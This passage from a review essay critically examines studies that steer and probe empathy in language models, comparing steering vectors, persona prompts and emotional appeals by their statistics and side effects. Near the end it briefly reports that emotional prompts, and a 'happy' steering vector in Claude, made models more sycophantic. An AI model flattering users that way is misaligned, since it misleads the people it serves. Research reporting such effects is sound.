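$$\sqrt{\frac{15+15+1}{12 \times 15 \times 15}} \approx 0.11.$$

Cadile's 100 random directions averaged an AUROC of 0.50, but with a standard deviation of 0.24, so many of them must have picked up a real difference between the texts, whether they scored above or below chance. Even a perfect AUROC of 1.00 is only 2.09 standard deviations above chance, so the test is too easy to show how good the probe is.

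The two sets of texts differ in more than empathy, including in vocabulary and subject. Cadile removed 41 empathy-related words, such as "compassion", and the AUROC stayed at 1.00. But the efficient texts still contained words about objectives and strategies, which could still distinguish them from the empathetic ones.

Cadile also found that the Phi-3 probe's readings correlated with human scores at $r = 0.71$ across 12 of Phi-3's own responses. With so few responses, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. All 12 readings were negative, and Cadile suggests that the probe may measure "absence of task focus" more than the presence of empathy. The sign alone is weak evidence for this, because the zero point of a projection is arbitrary. The way Cadile built the direction is a better reason to suspect it. A high reading on a text that involves neither a mission nor compassion, such as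 a cake recipe, would support the suspicion.

The probes for Qwen and Dolphin gave nearly unrelated readings on the same 12 responses ($r = -0.06$ and $0.18$). Cadile attributes this to each model having its own coordinates. Separate coordinates would explain why nobody can copy a direction from one model to another, but not why the readings disagree. The three models' activations have different lengths, so each probe must have read its own model's activations. If all three probes measured empathy, they should roughly agree on which responses were empathic, whatever their coordinates. Either the sample is too small to show the agreement or the probes measure different things.

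### Steering between the task and the person

In the coin-collecting scenario, adding the direction to Qwen at a strength of 10 made it stop to help the victim. Subtracting it at the same strength made the model mention the harassment but continue the mission. The overall success rates were 65.3% for Qwen, 61.7% for Phi-3 and 94.4% for Dolphin.

Cadile steered Qwen at eight nonzero strengths and Phi-3 at ten. Qwen's success rates for single scenarios are all multiples of 12.5%, and Phi-3's are multiples of 10%, so each rate is probably the share of strengths at which the response moved the intended way. If so, a useless vector would succeed about half the time, and the figures for Qwen and Phi-3 are not far above that. Cadile did not steer with random directions, which would have shown what success rate to expect from chance.

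In a scenario about suicide, steering succeeded exactly 50% of the time in both models at every layer for which Cadile gives results. Cadile interprets this as resistance to manipulation in a dangerous situation. But the models' responses were already quite empathetic before steering, so there may have been little room to increase their empathy.

Dolphin's average success rate of 94.4% is supposed to cover only steering towards empathy. Steering away from it produced empty replies, fragments of code and "move move move". But one of the rates in that average is 83.3%, or five out of six, and Dolphin was tested at only three positive steering strengths. The average may therefore include negative strengths, where an empty reply could have counted as successfully removing empathy.

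### Two directions and three instruments

Jisun used human-written replies from the EPITOME corpus to look for two directions in each of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The cognitive direction came from 100 replies with a strong interpretation and 100 with none, and the affective direction from 100 replies with a strong emotional reaction and 100 with none. The models read each reply as part of an exchange between a client and a counsellor, and Jisun recorded the activation at the last token before the model would begin writing.

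To check that the directions weren't just detecting empathic wording, Jisun used a separate small model to turn each text into a list of numbers, trained a classifier to reduce that list to one score, and removed from each projection whatever the score could predict. The two groups of replies still differed, though the gap between their averages fell from 1.33 to 2.32 standard deviations (Cohen's $d$) before the correction to 0.67 to 1.10 after it.

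For bell-shaped scores with equal spread, these figures convert to an AUROC of $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That gives about 0.83 to 0.95 before the correction and 0.68 to 0.78 after it. So a probe can detect empathy in human replies, but not perfectly, and some of what it detects is wording. The correction applies only to detection, because Jisun steered with the original directions, which still contain the wording.

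Three instruments scored the steered replies. GPT-4o and a language model from Moonshot AI rated cognitive and affective empathy from 1 to 7, and a retrained EPITOME classifier gave scores from 0 to 2. Before trusting a result of "no change", Jisun checked whether each instrument could detect the expected difference between replies to emotional messages and replies to factual questions.

All three instruments separated these replies on the affective side by at least 2.6 standard deviations in every model, but their results differed on the cognitive side. The table gives the separation in standard deviations.

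| Instrument, cognitive score | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.65 | 3.25 | 2.68 |
| Moonshot model | −0.06 | 0.36 | 1.53 |
| Classifier | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.67 |

### A quarter of the gap

Jisun then steered each model on 50 prompts, 40 of them emotional. The "natural gap" in the table is the difference in the classifier's affective scores between unsteered replies to emotional prompts and unsteered replies to neutral ones.

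| Model | Natural gap | Gain from adding the affective direction | Gain as a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.10 | +0.29 | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.39 | +0.11 | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.29 | +0.05 | 4% |

The 26% is Qwen's gain as a share of the natural gap. Replies to emotional prompts were already at the warm end of that gap, and steering made them somewhat warmer, so it did not move Qwen a quarter of the way from a cold reply to a warm one. Replies to neutral prompts barely changed, so Qwen's gain on the emotional prompts alone must have been about 0.36.

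The effect in Qwen looks real. The score rose steadily with steering strength, and 12 random directions of the same length raised it by only 0.016 on average. Adding the cognitive direction did not raise it. The Llama result is less certain because the effect appeared at layer 10 but not at layer 5, which Jisun had selected after correcting for wording. In Gemma, tripling the strength changed the text a great deal but barely changed the affective score.

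Readers probably wouldn't notice even Qwen's gain. Going from the strongest subtraction to the strongest addition raised GPT-4o's affective rating by 0.66 on its seven-point scale, less than the one full point Jisun had set as the smallest change of practical importance. The Moonshot model's ratings didn't confirm the rise. The classifier and the direction also derive from the same annotators' labels, so steering may have added the emotional vocabulary that the classifier scores highly.

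Large changes in the text are not evidence of control either. Jisun gives two replies to someone whose sibling has stopped talking to them after an argument. One begins with an expression of sympathy and the other with a remark about the pain in the person's voice. The replies share few words, but they comfort the person similarly, and GPT-4o gave them nearly the same ratings.

### Why the flat cognitive result is not a null result

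Adding the cognitive direction did not raise the cognitive score in any model. Jisun argues that the instruments could not have detected an effect of plausible size, so the result does not show that the direction has no effect on understanding.

Jisun tested this with 16 hand-written pairs of replies to emotional messages. The replies in each pair had the same warm opening and ending. In the middle, one showed more understanding by naming what the person was specifically going through, while the other acknowledged it in general terms. The classifier scored the more specific reply higher in only 11 of the 16 pairs, and the average difference was 0.12 on the scale from 0 to 2 ($p = 0.16$). Jisun therefore calls the effect of cognitive steering unmeasurable.

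This is a sensible standard, but 16 pairs are too few to establish that the classifier is insensitive. Reliably detecting a difference as consistent as the one Jisun observed would take more than 50 pairs, so the check shows only that the classifier's sensitivity remains unproven. Jisun also did not give the pairs to GPT-4o, the only instrument that had separated emotional from neutral replies in all three models. The classifier's cognitive scores fell slightly, by 0.11 to 0.15, when Jisun added the cognitive direction. None of these drops was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but they don't suggest a hidden improvement.

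### What ablation in Gemma adds

Removing a direction worked better than adding it in one case. When Jisun removed the cognitive direction from every layer and token of Gemma, the classifier's cognitive score fell from 0.31 to 0.11. If the classifier gave only 0s and 2s, the number of replies with a strong interpretation would have fallen from about eight in 50 to about three. The classifier had already detected a gap this large between Gemma's emotional and neutral prompts, so the objection to the flat result doesn't apply here.

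The ablated replies were also shorter, averaging 66 words where removing random directions left 100. GPT-4o's cognitive rating fell by 0.40, but its ratings went up by 0.0067 for every extra word. The missing 34 words would account for

$$34 \times 0.0067 \approx 0.23$$

of the drop. A fuller adjustment for length and prompt left a fall of 0.13, which might be chance. The classifier looks only at the first 64 tokens, and its drop stayed at 0.19 after the same adjustment.

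So something along this direction seems necessary for Gemma to write replies that the classifier labels as understanding. It may not be understanding itself, because the ablation could also have changed how specific or well organised the replies were. Removing the corresponding direction from Llama and Qwen had no visible effect, but with 15 prompts Jisun could have detected only changes of about a point or more. Small samples had already been misleading in this study, where one apparent affective effect in Llama shrank from 1.38 points with eight prompts to 0.62 with 50.

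### Two results for interpretations

Ha and colleagues raised the classifier's interpretations score in all three of their models, by 0.32 in Llama, whereas Jisun found no increase. Both used the same corpus and steered Llama-3.1-8B at nearly the same depth, so the choice of layer is unlikely to explain the difference.

The choice of token is a better candidate. Ha's vector comes from the last token of the human reply, when the model is still reading, whereas Jisun's comes from the point where the model is about to write. A model that has just read an understanding reply is not necessarily preparing to write another. Jisun also built a direction from the tokens of the models' own replies, which had little in common with the original (cosine similarities of 0.13 to 0.20). Steering with it also had little effect. But Jisun sorted those replies by the exchange that preceded them and never checked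 whether one group was more understanding than the other.

The doses differed as well. Ha's unit is the difference $m$ between the averages of the two groups, and Jisun's is the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the projections. If $\sigma$ is the spread within each group, then $m = d\sigma$, and a step of $\alpha\sigma$ equals

$$\frac{\alpha}{d}\, m.$$

With $d$ between 1.33 and 2.32, Jisun's highest strength of 8 converts to 3.4 to 6 of Ha's units, and Ha's team never went above 2. The conversion is rough because the gaps come from different tokens, but Jisun's steering was clearly not too weak. It was more likely too strong, and Gemma's replies collapsed into repetition at a strength of 8.

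The same kind of coarse classifier can produce both results, because it may miss a small gain in understanding but respond strongly to a change of style that raises some replies from 0 to 2. GPT-5-mini's almost unchanged scores for Ha's replies fit this explanation.

### Steering at selected points

Ha and Jisun both added their vectors at one layer that worked well or separated the groups well. *From Passive to Persuasive* describes a more targeted method, which first looks for the places in a model that determine whether a reply is kind or unkind. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B short dialogues in which one person says floods have destroyed whole villages and the other begins "That's". The reply could continue with a kind word ("devastating") or an unkind one ("fine").

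They then estimated how the model's preference for the kind word, $\Delta$, would change if they replaced one activation with the corresponding activation from a contrasting dialogue:

$$s_{\ell,t} \approx \left(h^{\text{clean}}_{\ell,t} - h^{\text{other}}_{\ell,t}\right)\cdot \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}.$$

This technique, attribution patching, needs far fewer runs than making each replacement separately. The largest effects for emotional support were in layer 2, over the last 15 tokens. The researchers built a vector from at least 11 supportive and 11 dismissive messages and added it only there. Three annotators rated the resulting text messages from 1 to 5.

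| Replies | Emotional quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Steered at the selected points | 3.50 | 3.53 |
| Steered at every layer and token | 2.61 | 2.76 |
| Unsteered | 2.38 | 2.54 |
| Prompted | 2.22 | 2.20 |

This is the most encouraging human evidence for steering empathic replies, and Jisun cites it as a sign that targeted steering can work where broader steering doesn't. But the experiment is small, and its comparison with steering at all 32 layers is uneven. The all-layer condition used the same vector and multiplier at every layer, so it added far more in total, and a vector from layer 2 may not represent the same thing in layer 30. A fairer test would add the same total amount at one randomly chosen layer.

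The researchers chose the multiplier by how positive the replies sounded, but a positive reply isn't necessarily empathic. When one person mentioned going sledding with roommates, the steered reply congratulated them on having "grown up into such an amazing person". Another steered reply answered a message about beach plans with an invented story about a night of drinking. The researchers attribute these failures to the fixed vector, which adds warmth whether or not the situation calls for it.

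The researchers report that in longer conversations, about 78% of replies were positive both with and without steering, compared with 33% with a prompt, so steering can't explain the increase over prompting.

### What readers notice

Diallo and colleagues provide much larger human samples, but for emotional tone rather than empathy. Their prompts asked for things like a comment on a customer's review, and none involved a person who needed comforting.

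The paper's headline effect sizes are 0.616 for disgust and 0.540 for fear. Each is a partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains after excluding the variation explained by other factors. These two figures measure the effect of which emotion vector the researchers added. The strength of the added vector had a smaller effect, 0.291 for disgust ratings and 0.113 for fear ratings. The strength figures somewhat understate the control because they average over all six vectors, including ones such as joy that wouldn't be expected to make a text more frightening.

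Steering strength had its largest effect on clarity (0.488), more than on the rating of any emotion. Clarity stayed about the same up to a strength of roughly 0.15 and then fell. The highest ratings for disgust and fear came at a strength of 0.35, so a developer could not get that much of either emotion without making the text harder to understand.

Readers also perceived side effects that the automatic emotion classifier missed. They found texts steered towards anger more disgusted and sadder as well, while the classifier mostly detected only the intended emotion. Its anger score barely rose even for texts steered towards anger. For disgust, fear and sadness, the classifier's scores closely followed the human averages, with correlations above 0.97, but each correlation compares two rising curves at only eight points.

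Individual readers disagreed a good deal. On a scale where 1 is perfect reliability, a single rater's judgments scored between 0.24 and 0.43 for every emotion except surprise, and the average of ten raters scored between 0.71 and 0.87. This disagreement may partly explain why Jisun's six volunteers failed to identify the more understanding of two replies (21 correct out of 47) as well as the warmer one. Their votes on Qwen were inconclusive, with 13 for the steered reply, 16 for the unsteered one and 19 ties.

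### Who can judge empathy

If untrained readers are this unreliable, researchers might use experts or language models instead. In a 2026 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kumar and colleagues compared ratings from three communication experts, a larger group of crowdworkers and three language models on 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The raters answered 21 questions from four rating schemes, including EPITOME.

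Agreement between pairs of experts had a median of 0.58 across these questions. Agreement between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts had a median of 0.60. The model's ratings therefore seem to be as good as an expert's, but the two figures are not quite comparable, because Kumar and colleagues compared Gemini with the median of all three experts, which is steadier than any one of them. If these measures behave roughly like correlations, a fourth expert as good as the others would agree with the average of the three at about

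$$\frac{0.58}{\sqrt{(1 + 2\times 0.58)/3}} \approx 0.68.$$

Gemini would then fall a little short of an expert. It also tended to agree more with the experts on questions where they agreed more with one another ($r = 0.67$ across the questions). This pattern was much weaker for the crowdworkers ($r = 0.17$).

This supports using language models to judge differences between ordinary conversations. It doesn't show that they can detect the smaller differences that steering makes, or avoid being misled by the odd text it sometimes produces. Jisun's two model judges agreed well on affective empathy but poorly on cognitive empathy, where agreement ranged from −0.02 in Qwen to 0.44 in Gemma.

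Better questions might help measure the cognitive side. The experts agreed poorly on EPITOME's interpretations but fairly well on whether a reply would make the other person *feel* understood. However, that second question belongs to a scheme in which the experts' answers to eight of the nine questions overlapped heavily, so a reply that seemed caring probably also seemed understanding. This makes it hard to test whether steering has made a model more understanding and not just warmer, because experts answer the first question inconsistently and the second may not distinguish the two.

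## How prompting differs from steering

Steering changed empathy scores only modestly in most of these experiments. Developers can also use a much simpler method and ask for warmth in the prompt. Both methods can produce a warm reply, but they work differently inside the model, so their successes support different conclusions about where the ability resides.

### One warm reply, produced both ways

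Suppose the user whose dog has died writes to a model twice. In one run, a developer prompts the model to answer as an old friend. In the other, the developer leaves out that instruction, and software adds a warmth vector at layer 15 to every token of the reply. By chance, the two replies are identical.

In the prompted run, every layer processes the words "old friend", and later tokens can attend to them. If $P$ is the set of prompt tokens and $M$ is everything else, the simplified formula for attention splits into two sums:

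$$o_t = \sum_{s \in P} a_{t,s}\, W h_s + \sum_{s \in M} a_{t,s}\, W h_s.$$

The prompt adds the first sum. It also shrinks the second slightly, because the weights $a_{t,s}$ have to add up to 1. Both effects vary from token to token. The model might give "old friend" a lot of weight when it chooses its opening words and hardly any when it is halfway through the word "blanket".

In the steered run the first sum is missing, and layer 15 adds the same $\alpha v$ at every token of the reply. Given the same text, the layers below it compute exactly what they would without steering. A probe at layer 5 therefore could not detect the steering, though it might distinguish the prompted run from an ordinary one. The layers above 15 process the altered activations and can also use those of earlier tokens in the reply.

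Neither prompting nor steering changes the model's weights. If the developer deletes the instruction or stops adding the vector, the next conversation starts from the same model as before.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats prompting as a form of activation steering in which the strength differs at each token. The comparison is useful, but it works in only one direction. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under certain assumptions, almost surely no prompt reproduces the internal state that steering creates. Roughly, this is because the number of prompts of a given length is finite, while activations can vary continuously. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, for example, allows $10^{100}$ prompts of 20 tokens. Adding a vector from outside will nearly always produce a state between the ones those prompts can reach.

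The proof concerns exact internal states. A prompt might still produce a state close to the steered one, and two different states can produce the same words, as in the example of the dog. But the proof does mean that steering may produce behaviour that no prompt could. Mishra and colleagues warn against treating successful steering as evidence of what prompts can do.

Both runs show that the weights can turn some activation into a warm reply. The prompted run also shows that ordinary text can produce such an activation. If the prompt includes sample replies, the run is weaker evidence of stored competence, since the model might copy their phrasing. A steering vector supplies no sentences to copy, so the later layers must generate the reply. But the vector may do little more than make words such as "sorry" more likely. In both runs, anything specific to this dog must come from the user's message.

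### Where persona prompts move the activations

Ha and colleagues measured how much prompts and steering vectors overlap. They put a line such as "You are a cynical person." before each of 200 requests for support and compared the replies with those for "You are a person." The table shows the change in the classifiers' scores for four of their ten personas.

| Persona | Emotional reactions: Llama / Qwen / Mistral | Interpretations: Llama / Qwen / Mistral |
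|---|---|---|
| Empathetic person | +0.175 / +0.095 / +0.155 | −0.25 / +0.17 / +0.05 |
| Cynical person | −0.55 / −0.735 / −0.385 | −0.33 / +0.06 / +0.09 |
| Psychotherapist | −0.08 / −0.035 / −0.12 | −0.27 / +0.20 / +0.04 |
| Engineer | −0.175 / −0.27 / −0.125 | +0.21 / −0.09 / −0.01 |

In every model, the single word "cynical" lowered emotional reactions more than subtracting the emotional-reactions vector once did (0.215 to 0.29). The effects on interpretations were much less consistent. Oddly, the psychotherapist persona lowered emotional reactions in all three models, perhaps because the models associate therapists with professional restraint.

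The researchers then recorded the activations at layer 15, averaged over the tokens of each reply, and subtracted the average for the neutral persona. This gives a shift $d$ for each persona. They computed the share of its squared length that lies in the subspace spanned by their three empathy vectors:

$$f = \frac{\lVert d_{\text{in}} \rVert^2}{\lVert d \rVert^2}.$$

Averaged over personas, the share of the shift's squared length that lay in the subspace was 2.6% in Llama, 3.0% in Mistral and 3.1% in Qwen. A shift of length 10 has a squared length of 100, of which about 3 lies in the subspace. The part inside the subspace then has a length of about $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.7$, and the part outside has a length of about $\sqrt{97} \approx 9.8$.

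A share of 3% is small but well above chance. If a shift in Llama or Mistral were equally likely to point in any direction, a random three-dimensional subspace would capture $3/4096$, or 0.07%, of it on average. Real shifts favour some directions over others, so Ha's team uses 0.07% only as a rough reference.

The empathy vectors could explain more than 3% of a persona's effect on empathy, because a persona also changes vocabulary, sentence length and subject matter, all of which can move the activations a long way. If empathy depended only on the part of the shift with length 1.7, that part would account for the whole change in empathy despite being a small share of the shift.

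A better comparison is how far steering and persona prompts move the activations along the emotional-reactions vector for a similar change in score. In Llama and Mistral, steering changed the score and the projection onto the vector together, while many personas changed the score with little movement along the vector. The largest change in cosine similarity for any persona was 0.055. This supports the team's view that most personas affect empathy by some means other than this vector. The exception is "cynical", for which the score and the projection moved together most clearly. The comparison is less informative in Qwen, where even steering barely changed the projection.

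Some of the mismatch may come from how the vectors and shifts were measured. Ha's vectors use the last token of human-written replies, while the persona shifts use all the tokens of model-written replies. Jisun found that directions from those two kinds of text had little in common. A cynical reply also contains different words from a neutral one, so part of the shift results from the reply and could not have caused it. The team could remove that part by running the model on one fixed reply under both personas.

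Adding the emotional-reactions vector did not cancel a persona's effect either. Llama scored 1.03 for emotional reactions with the persona "black person" and 1.14 with "person". After steering, the scores were 1.08 and 1.26, so the gap grew from 0.11 to 0.18. The persona and the vector evidently do not adjust the same quantity.

### Three written instructions

Ha's team also tried asking for empathy directly, using three different instructions and a fourth condition with no instruction. One instruction was "Respond empathetically to the seeker." Another asked the model to acknowledge the person's feelings warmly and compassionately. A longer one asked it to reflect the situation, show understanding and ask one open-ended question.

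The table compares the gain from an instruction with the gain from steering at a strength of 2, the highest tested. The rows for emotional reactions and interpretations use the general instruction, and the row for explorations uses the instruction to ask a question.

| Component | Model | Gain from instruction | Gain from steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | Llama | +0.30 | +0.065 |
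| Emotional reactions | Qwen | +0.22 | +0.235 |
| Emotional reactions | Mistral | +0.32 | +0.155 |
| Interpretations | Llama | +0.14 | +1.08 |
| Interpretations | Qwen | +0.45 | +0.47 |
| Interpretations | Mistral | +0.14 | +1.36 |
| Explorations | Llama | +1.10 | +0.93 |
| Explorations | Qwen | +1.66 | +0.35 |
| Explorations | Mistral | +1.51 | +0.68 |

The instruction did better for explorations in every model, as expected, since it told the model to ask a question. Steering did far better for interpretations in Llama and Mistral, but GPT-5-mini largely failed to confirm those scores. Steering at this strength also made Llama worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, which is higher when predictions are worse, rose from 8.04 to between 8.58 and 10.13, depending on the vector.

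None of the three instructions isolated one component of empathy, but none asked for interpretations alone or explorations alone. The request for warmth came fairly close in Llama, raising emotional reactions by 0.45 and lowering the other two scores by less than 0.1 each. The instruction that asked for a question also shortened replies in all three models. In Qwen, replies went from 127 to 69 tokens, and emotional reactions fell by 0.47.

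The comparison with steering is also uneven because the prompted models received the conversation in their usual chat format, while the steered ones received plain text. This difference alone raised Mistral's starting score for emotional reactions from 1.03 to 1.47. Ha and colleagues present the instructions as a reference for scale and leave carefully optimised prompts to future work.

### Direct comparisons

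Evaluations designed to compare the methods have mostly measured emotional tone and personality. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, tested several ways of giving a model an emotion. In the open-ended tasks, the model described its feelings, recounted an invented memory or completed an ambiguous story, and GPT-4o judged which emotion the text expressed. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B.

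| Method | Text expresses the target emotion | Fluency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 77.5% | 4.8 |
| Instruction with examples | 87.3% | 4.6 |
| Vector added at layers 16 and 17 | 74.6% | 4.3 |
| Vector added at all layers | 92.4% | 2.4 |
| Finetuning on emotional text | 73.5% | 4.8 |

Adding a vector at all layers produced the target emotion most often, but the text was barely readable. Among the methods that kept an average fluency of at least 4, the prompt with examples did best. People who judged a sample of the texts ranked the methods in much the same order as GPT-4o did. Results for the other three models were broadly similar.

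Prompts gave less control over intensity than vectors did. Asking for a slight or an intense emotion changed the perceived tone, but the emotion appeared about equally often. With vectors, intensity rose steadily with steering strength. The two methods shared some side effects. It was easier to get harmful answers from Llama when either a vector or a prompt made it joyful, so the emotional state or style may matter more for this effect than the method used to produce it.

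*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared prompting and steering across 50 behaviours in the same Llama model. GPT-4.1 scored each reply from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Prompting | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as agreeableness | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| Harmful tendencies, such as deception | 69.4 | 71.3 |
| Recognisable types, such as pirates | 88.7 | 67.1 |
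| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 89.1 | 51.4 |

They interpret this as a difference between disposition and knowledge. A vector can make a model more agreeable, but it can't supply the facts of Marie Curie's life. That seems plausible, though the study steered at only one layer, and the best layer may differ between behaviours. This table also fits poorly with the paper's results on steering strength, where types such as pirates reached higher peak scores than personality traits.

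Steering and prompting tied on personality, but steering looks worse once the quality of the replies is considered. Averaged over all behaviours, steered replies scored 44.0 for relevance to the question, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. They scored 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 with prompting. An agreeable reply that ignores what the user said would do little to help someone in distress.

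Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, used both prompting and steering to change the sentiment and other properties of summaries. In the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion weights, a prompt encouraging optimism raised average sentiment from −0.08 to 0.27. Steering raised it to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2. In larger models the two methods were about equally effective.

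Combining prompting and steering worked best. Gemma 12B reached an average sentiment of about 0.5 with a prompt and a steering strength of 0.5, whereas steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5. Strong steering damaged the text with or without a prompt. As the strength increased, the summaries first included invented events that suited the requested tone, then repeated the same words. Such inventions are a particular risk for empathy, because a reply can sound caring while describing something that never happened to the user.

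### What could reconcile the results

Prompting beat steering in one comparison and tied with it in another. The difference in prompts is a better explanation than model size, which can't be the cause because Banayeeanzade's and Bas's main results come from the same model. Bas and Novak used a one-line description. Banayeeanzade's team found that a plain instruction at medium intensity produced the target emotion 74.6% of the time, the same rate as the best vector that kept the output fluent. Only prompts with examples or detailed descriptions did clearly better. So for a broad trait, a vector may be about as good as a short instruction, while a prompt with examples or more detail beats both.

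Prompts can also fail because the model pays too little attention to them. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, multiplied the attention given to the instruction's tokens by a constant $m$ before rescaling the weights to add up to 1. If the instruction originally received a share $p$ of the attention, its new share is

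$$\frac{mp}{mp + 1 - p}.$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $m = 5$, the instruction's share of attention rises from 10% to 36%. On emotion tasks in Llama-3-8B, the instruction alone succeeded 69% of the time, the best steering vector 53%, and the instruction with boosted attention 88%. The prompt already contained what the model needed, so the instruction alone fell short partly because the model made too little use of it.

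Boosting attention to the instruction leaves less for the user's message. Another method, which forces a minimum share of attention onto the instruction, succeeded 93% of the time. But at a high setting, it made the model answer a question about the definition of art by describing only its own sadness. An instruction to be compassionate could similarly make the model overlook what a grieving user said.

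How the vector is built also matters. With the same dataset, layers and strength, Banayeeanzade's vectors produced the target emotion 61.5% of the time when built from the last token and 74.5% when built from the average over all tokens, and the averaged vectors also produced more fluent text. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) sets out to test this choice separately, comparing last-token and averaged vectors built from prompts, replies or both. Ha and Jisun both built their main vectors from last tokens, so their results may understate what steering can do for empathy.

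An ordinary steering vector also has the same strength at every token, whereas a prompt's effect can vary from token to token. Suppose a prompt moves the activation by 4 at one token out of four and leaves the others alone. A constant vector with the same average has a strength of 1, which is too weak at the token where the change matters, but a strength of 4 disturbs the other three. This may be why strong steering damages text more than prompting does. Braun's team tried switching the vector off at tokens where the activation already lay further along the direction than the average positive example. This reduced the damage to the text but also weakened the control.

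How well steering works also depends on the type of behaviour. When the name "Marie Curie" is in the prompt, every layer can process it and later tokens can attend to it. A vector added at layer 15 bypasses the layers below and adds the same numbers whether the question is about radium or her childhood. Empathy is partly like personality and partly like biography. A fixed vector might supply a warm tone, which is a broad trait. Understanding a user depends on what they said, which a vector can't contain, although it might make the model use their message more.

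These differences might account for most of the disagreement. But they don't explain, for example, why the circuit that Wang and colleagues studied matched prompting in Llama but not in Qwen.

### Vectors made from prompts

Prompts can move activations along known directions, even though Ha found that personas mostly miss the empathy vectors. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that builds such directions from prompts. As *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes it, the model answers questions under two opposed prompts, one encouraging a trait such as evil and the other suppressing it. A judge discards replies that are incoherent or don't show the intended behaviour. Researchers then average the activations over the tokens of the remaining replies for each prompt and subtract one average from the other.

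Other researchers have used the recipe widely. *Neural Transparency* (2025) applies it to Llama-3.2-3B with five pairs of opposed prompts and 400 replies. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) starts from a list of 240 traits, including "speculative" and "acerbic".

Some of the agreement between such prompts and their vector is automatic. If $\bar h^+$ and $\bar h^-$ are the average activations under the two prompts and $v = \bar h^+ - \bar h^-$, the difference between their projections is

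$$(\bar h^+ - \bar h^-)\cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert} = \lVert v \rVert,$$

which is positive for any two prompts that have different effects, including a pair about semicolons. It is not automatic that adding the vector without the prompt will produce the trait. Bas and Novak followed a version of this recipe, and for personality traits their vectors expressed the trait as strongly as prompts did. For those traits, then, a prompt does move activations along a direction that can produce the behaviour by itself.

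A stricter test uses personas that played no part in building the vectors. Ha's experiment did this, and only "cynical" clearly passed. But Ha's vectors come from human replies with different empathy scores, which may not be the right source for describing what a persona does. The team could build a vector from opposed prompts, such as "empathetic" and "cynical", and measure how far the engineer and psychotherapist personas move along it. If the movement predicted their empathy scores, the 3% would mostly reflect the choice of vectors. If not, the personas would differ in some way that no single direction captures.

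### Emotional appeals

A user may also write "Please get this right, I'm terrified of losing my job." This gives the model information about the user, whereas a persona prompt asks it to adopt a character or tone. Researchers usually measure whether such a statement makes the answer more accurate rather than whether it makes it kinder.

EmotionPrompt, an early technique of this kind, changed performance in six models across 45 tasks, according to *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026). A later paper, *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026), finds that different questions benefit from different emotional framings. For example, a framing that raised accuracy by 4 points on half the questions and lowered it by 4 on the rest would have no average effect, but using it only where it helps would raise overall accuracy by 2 points. The paper's method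 for choosing a framing for each question gave more reliable gains than using no emotion or the average of the fixed framings, though the best fixed framing would have been a harder comparison.

An appeal could work through its meaning or just through its vocabulary. To distinguish these, *Relational Intervention* introduces emotional text when a model is stuck on a broken tool and compares its effect with that of a scrambled version. If the scrambled text helped just as much, the model would be responding to the words rather than their meaning.

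Emotional appeals may also make models more agreeable. Patel and Liang (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, tested prompts expressing joy, encouragement, anger and insecurity. The positive prompts led to more accurate and less toxic answers, but also more sycophantic ones. This preprint is by two high-school students and needs replication. The rise in sycophancy resembles what Sofroniew's team found when they added the "happy" vector to Claude, but the cause could be different. In Claude, the directions for the present speaker's emotion and the other speaker's are nearly perpendicular, so a cheerful user doesn't necessarily put the assistant in the state that steering produces.
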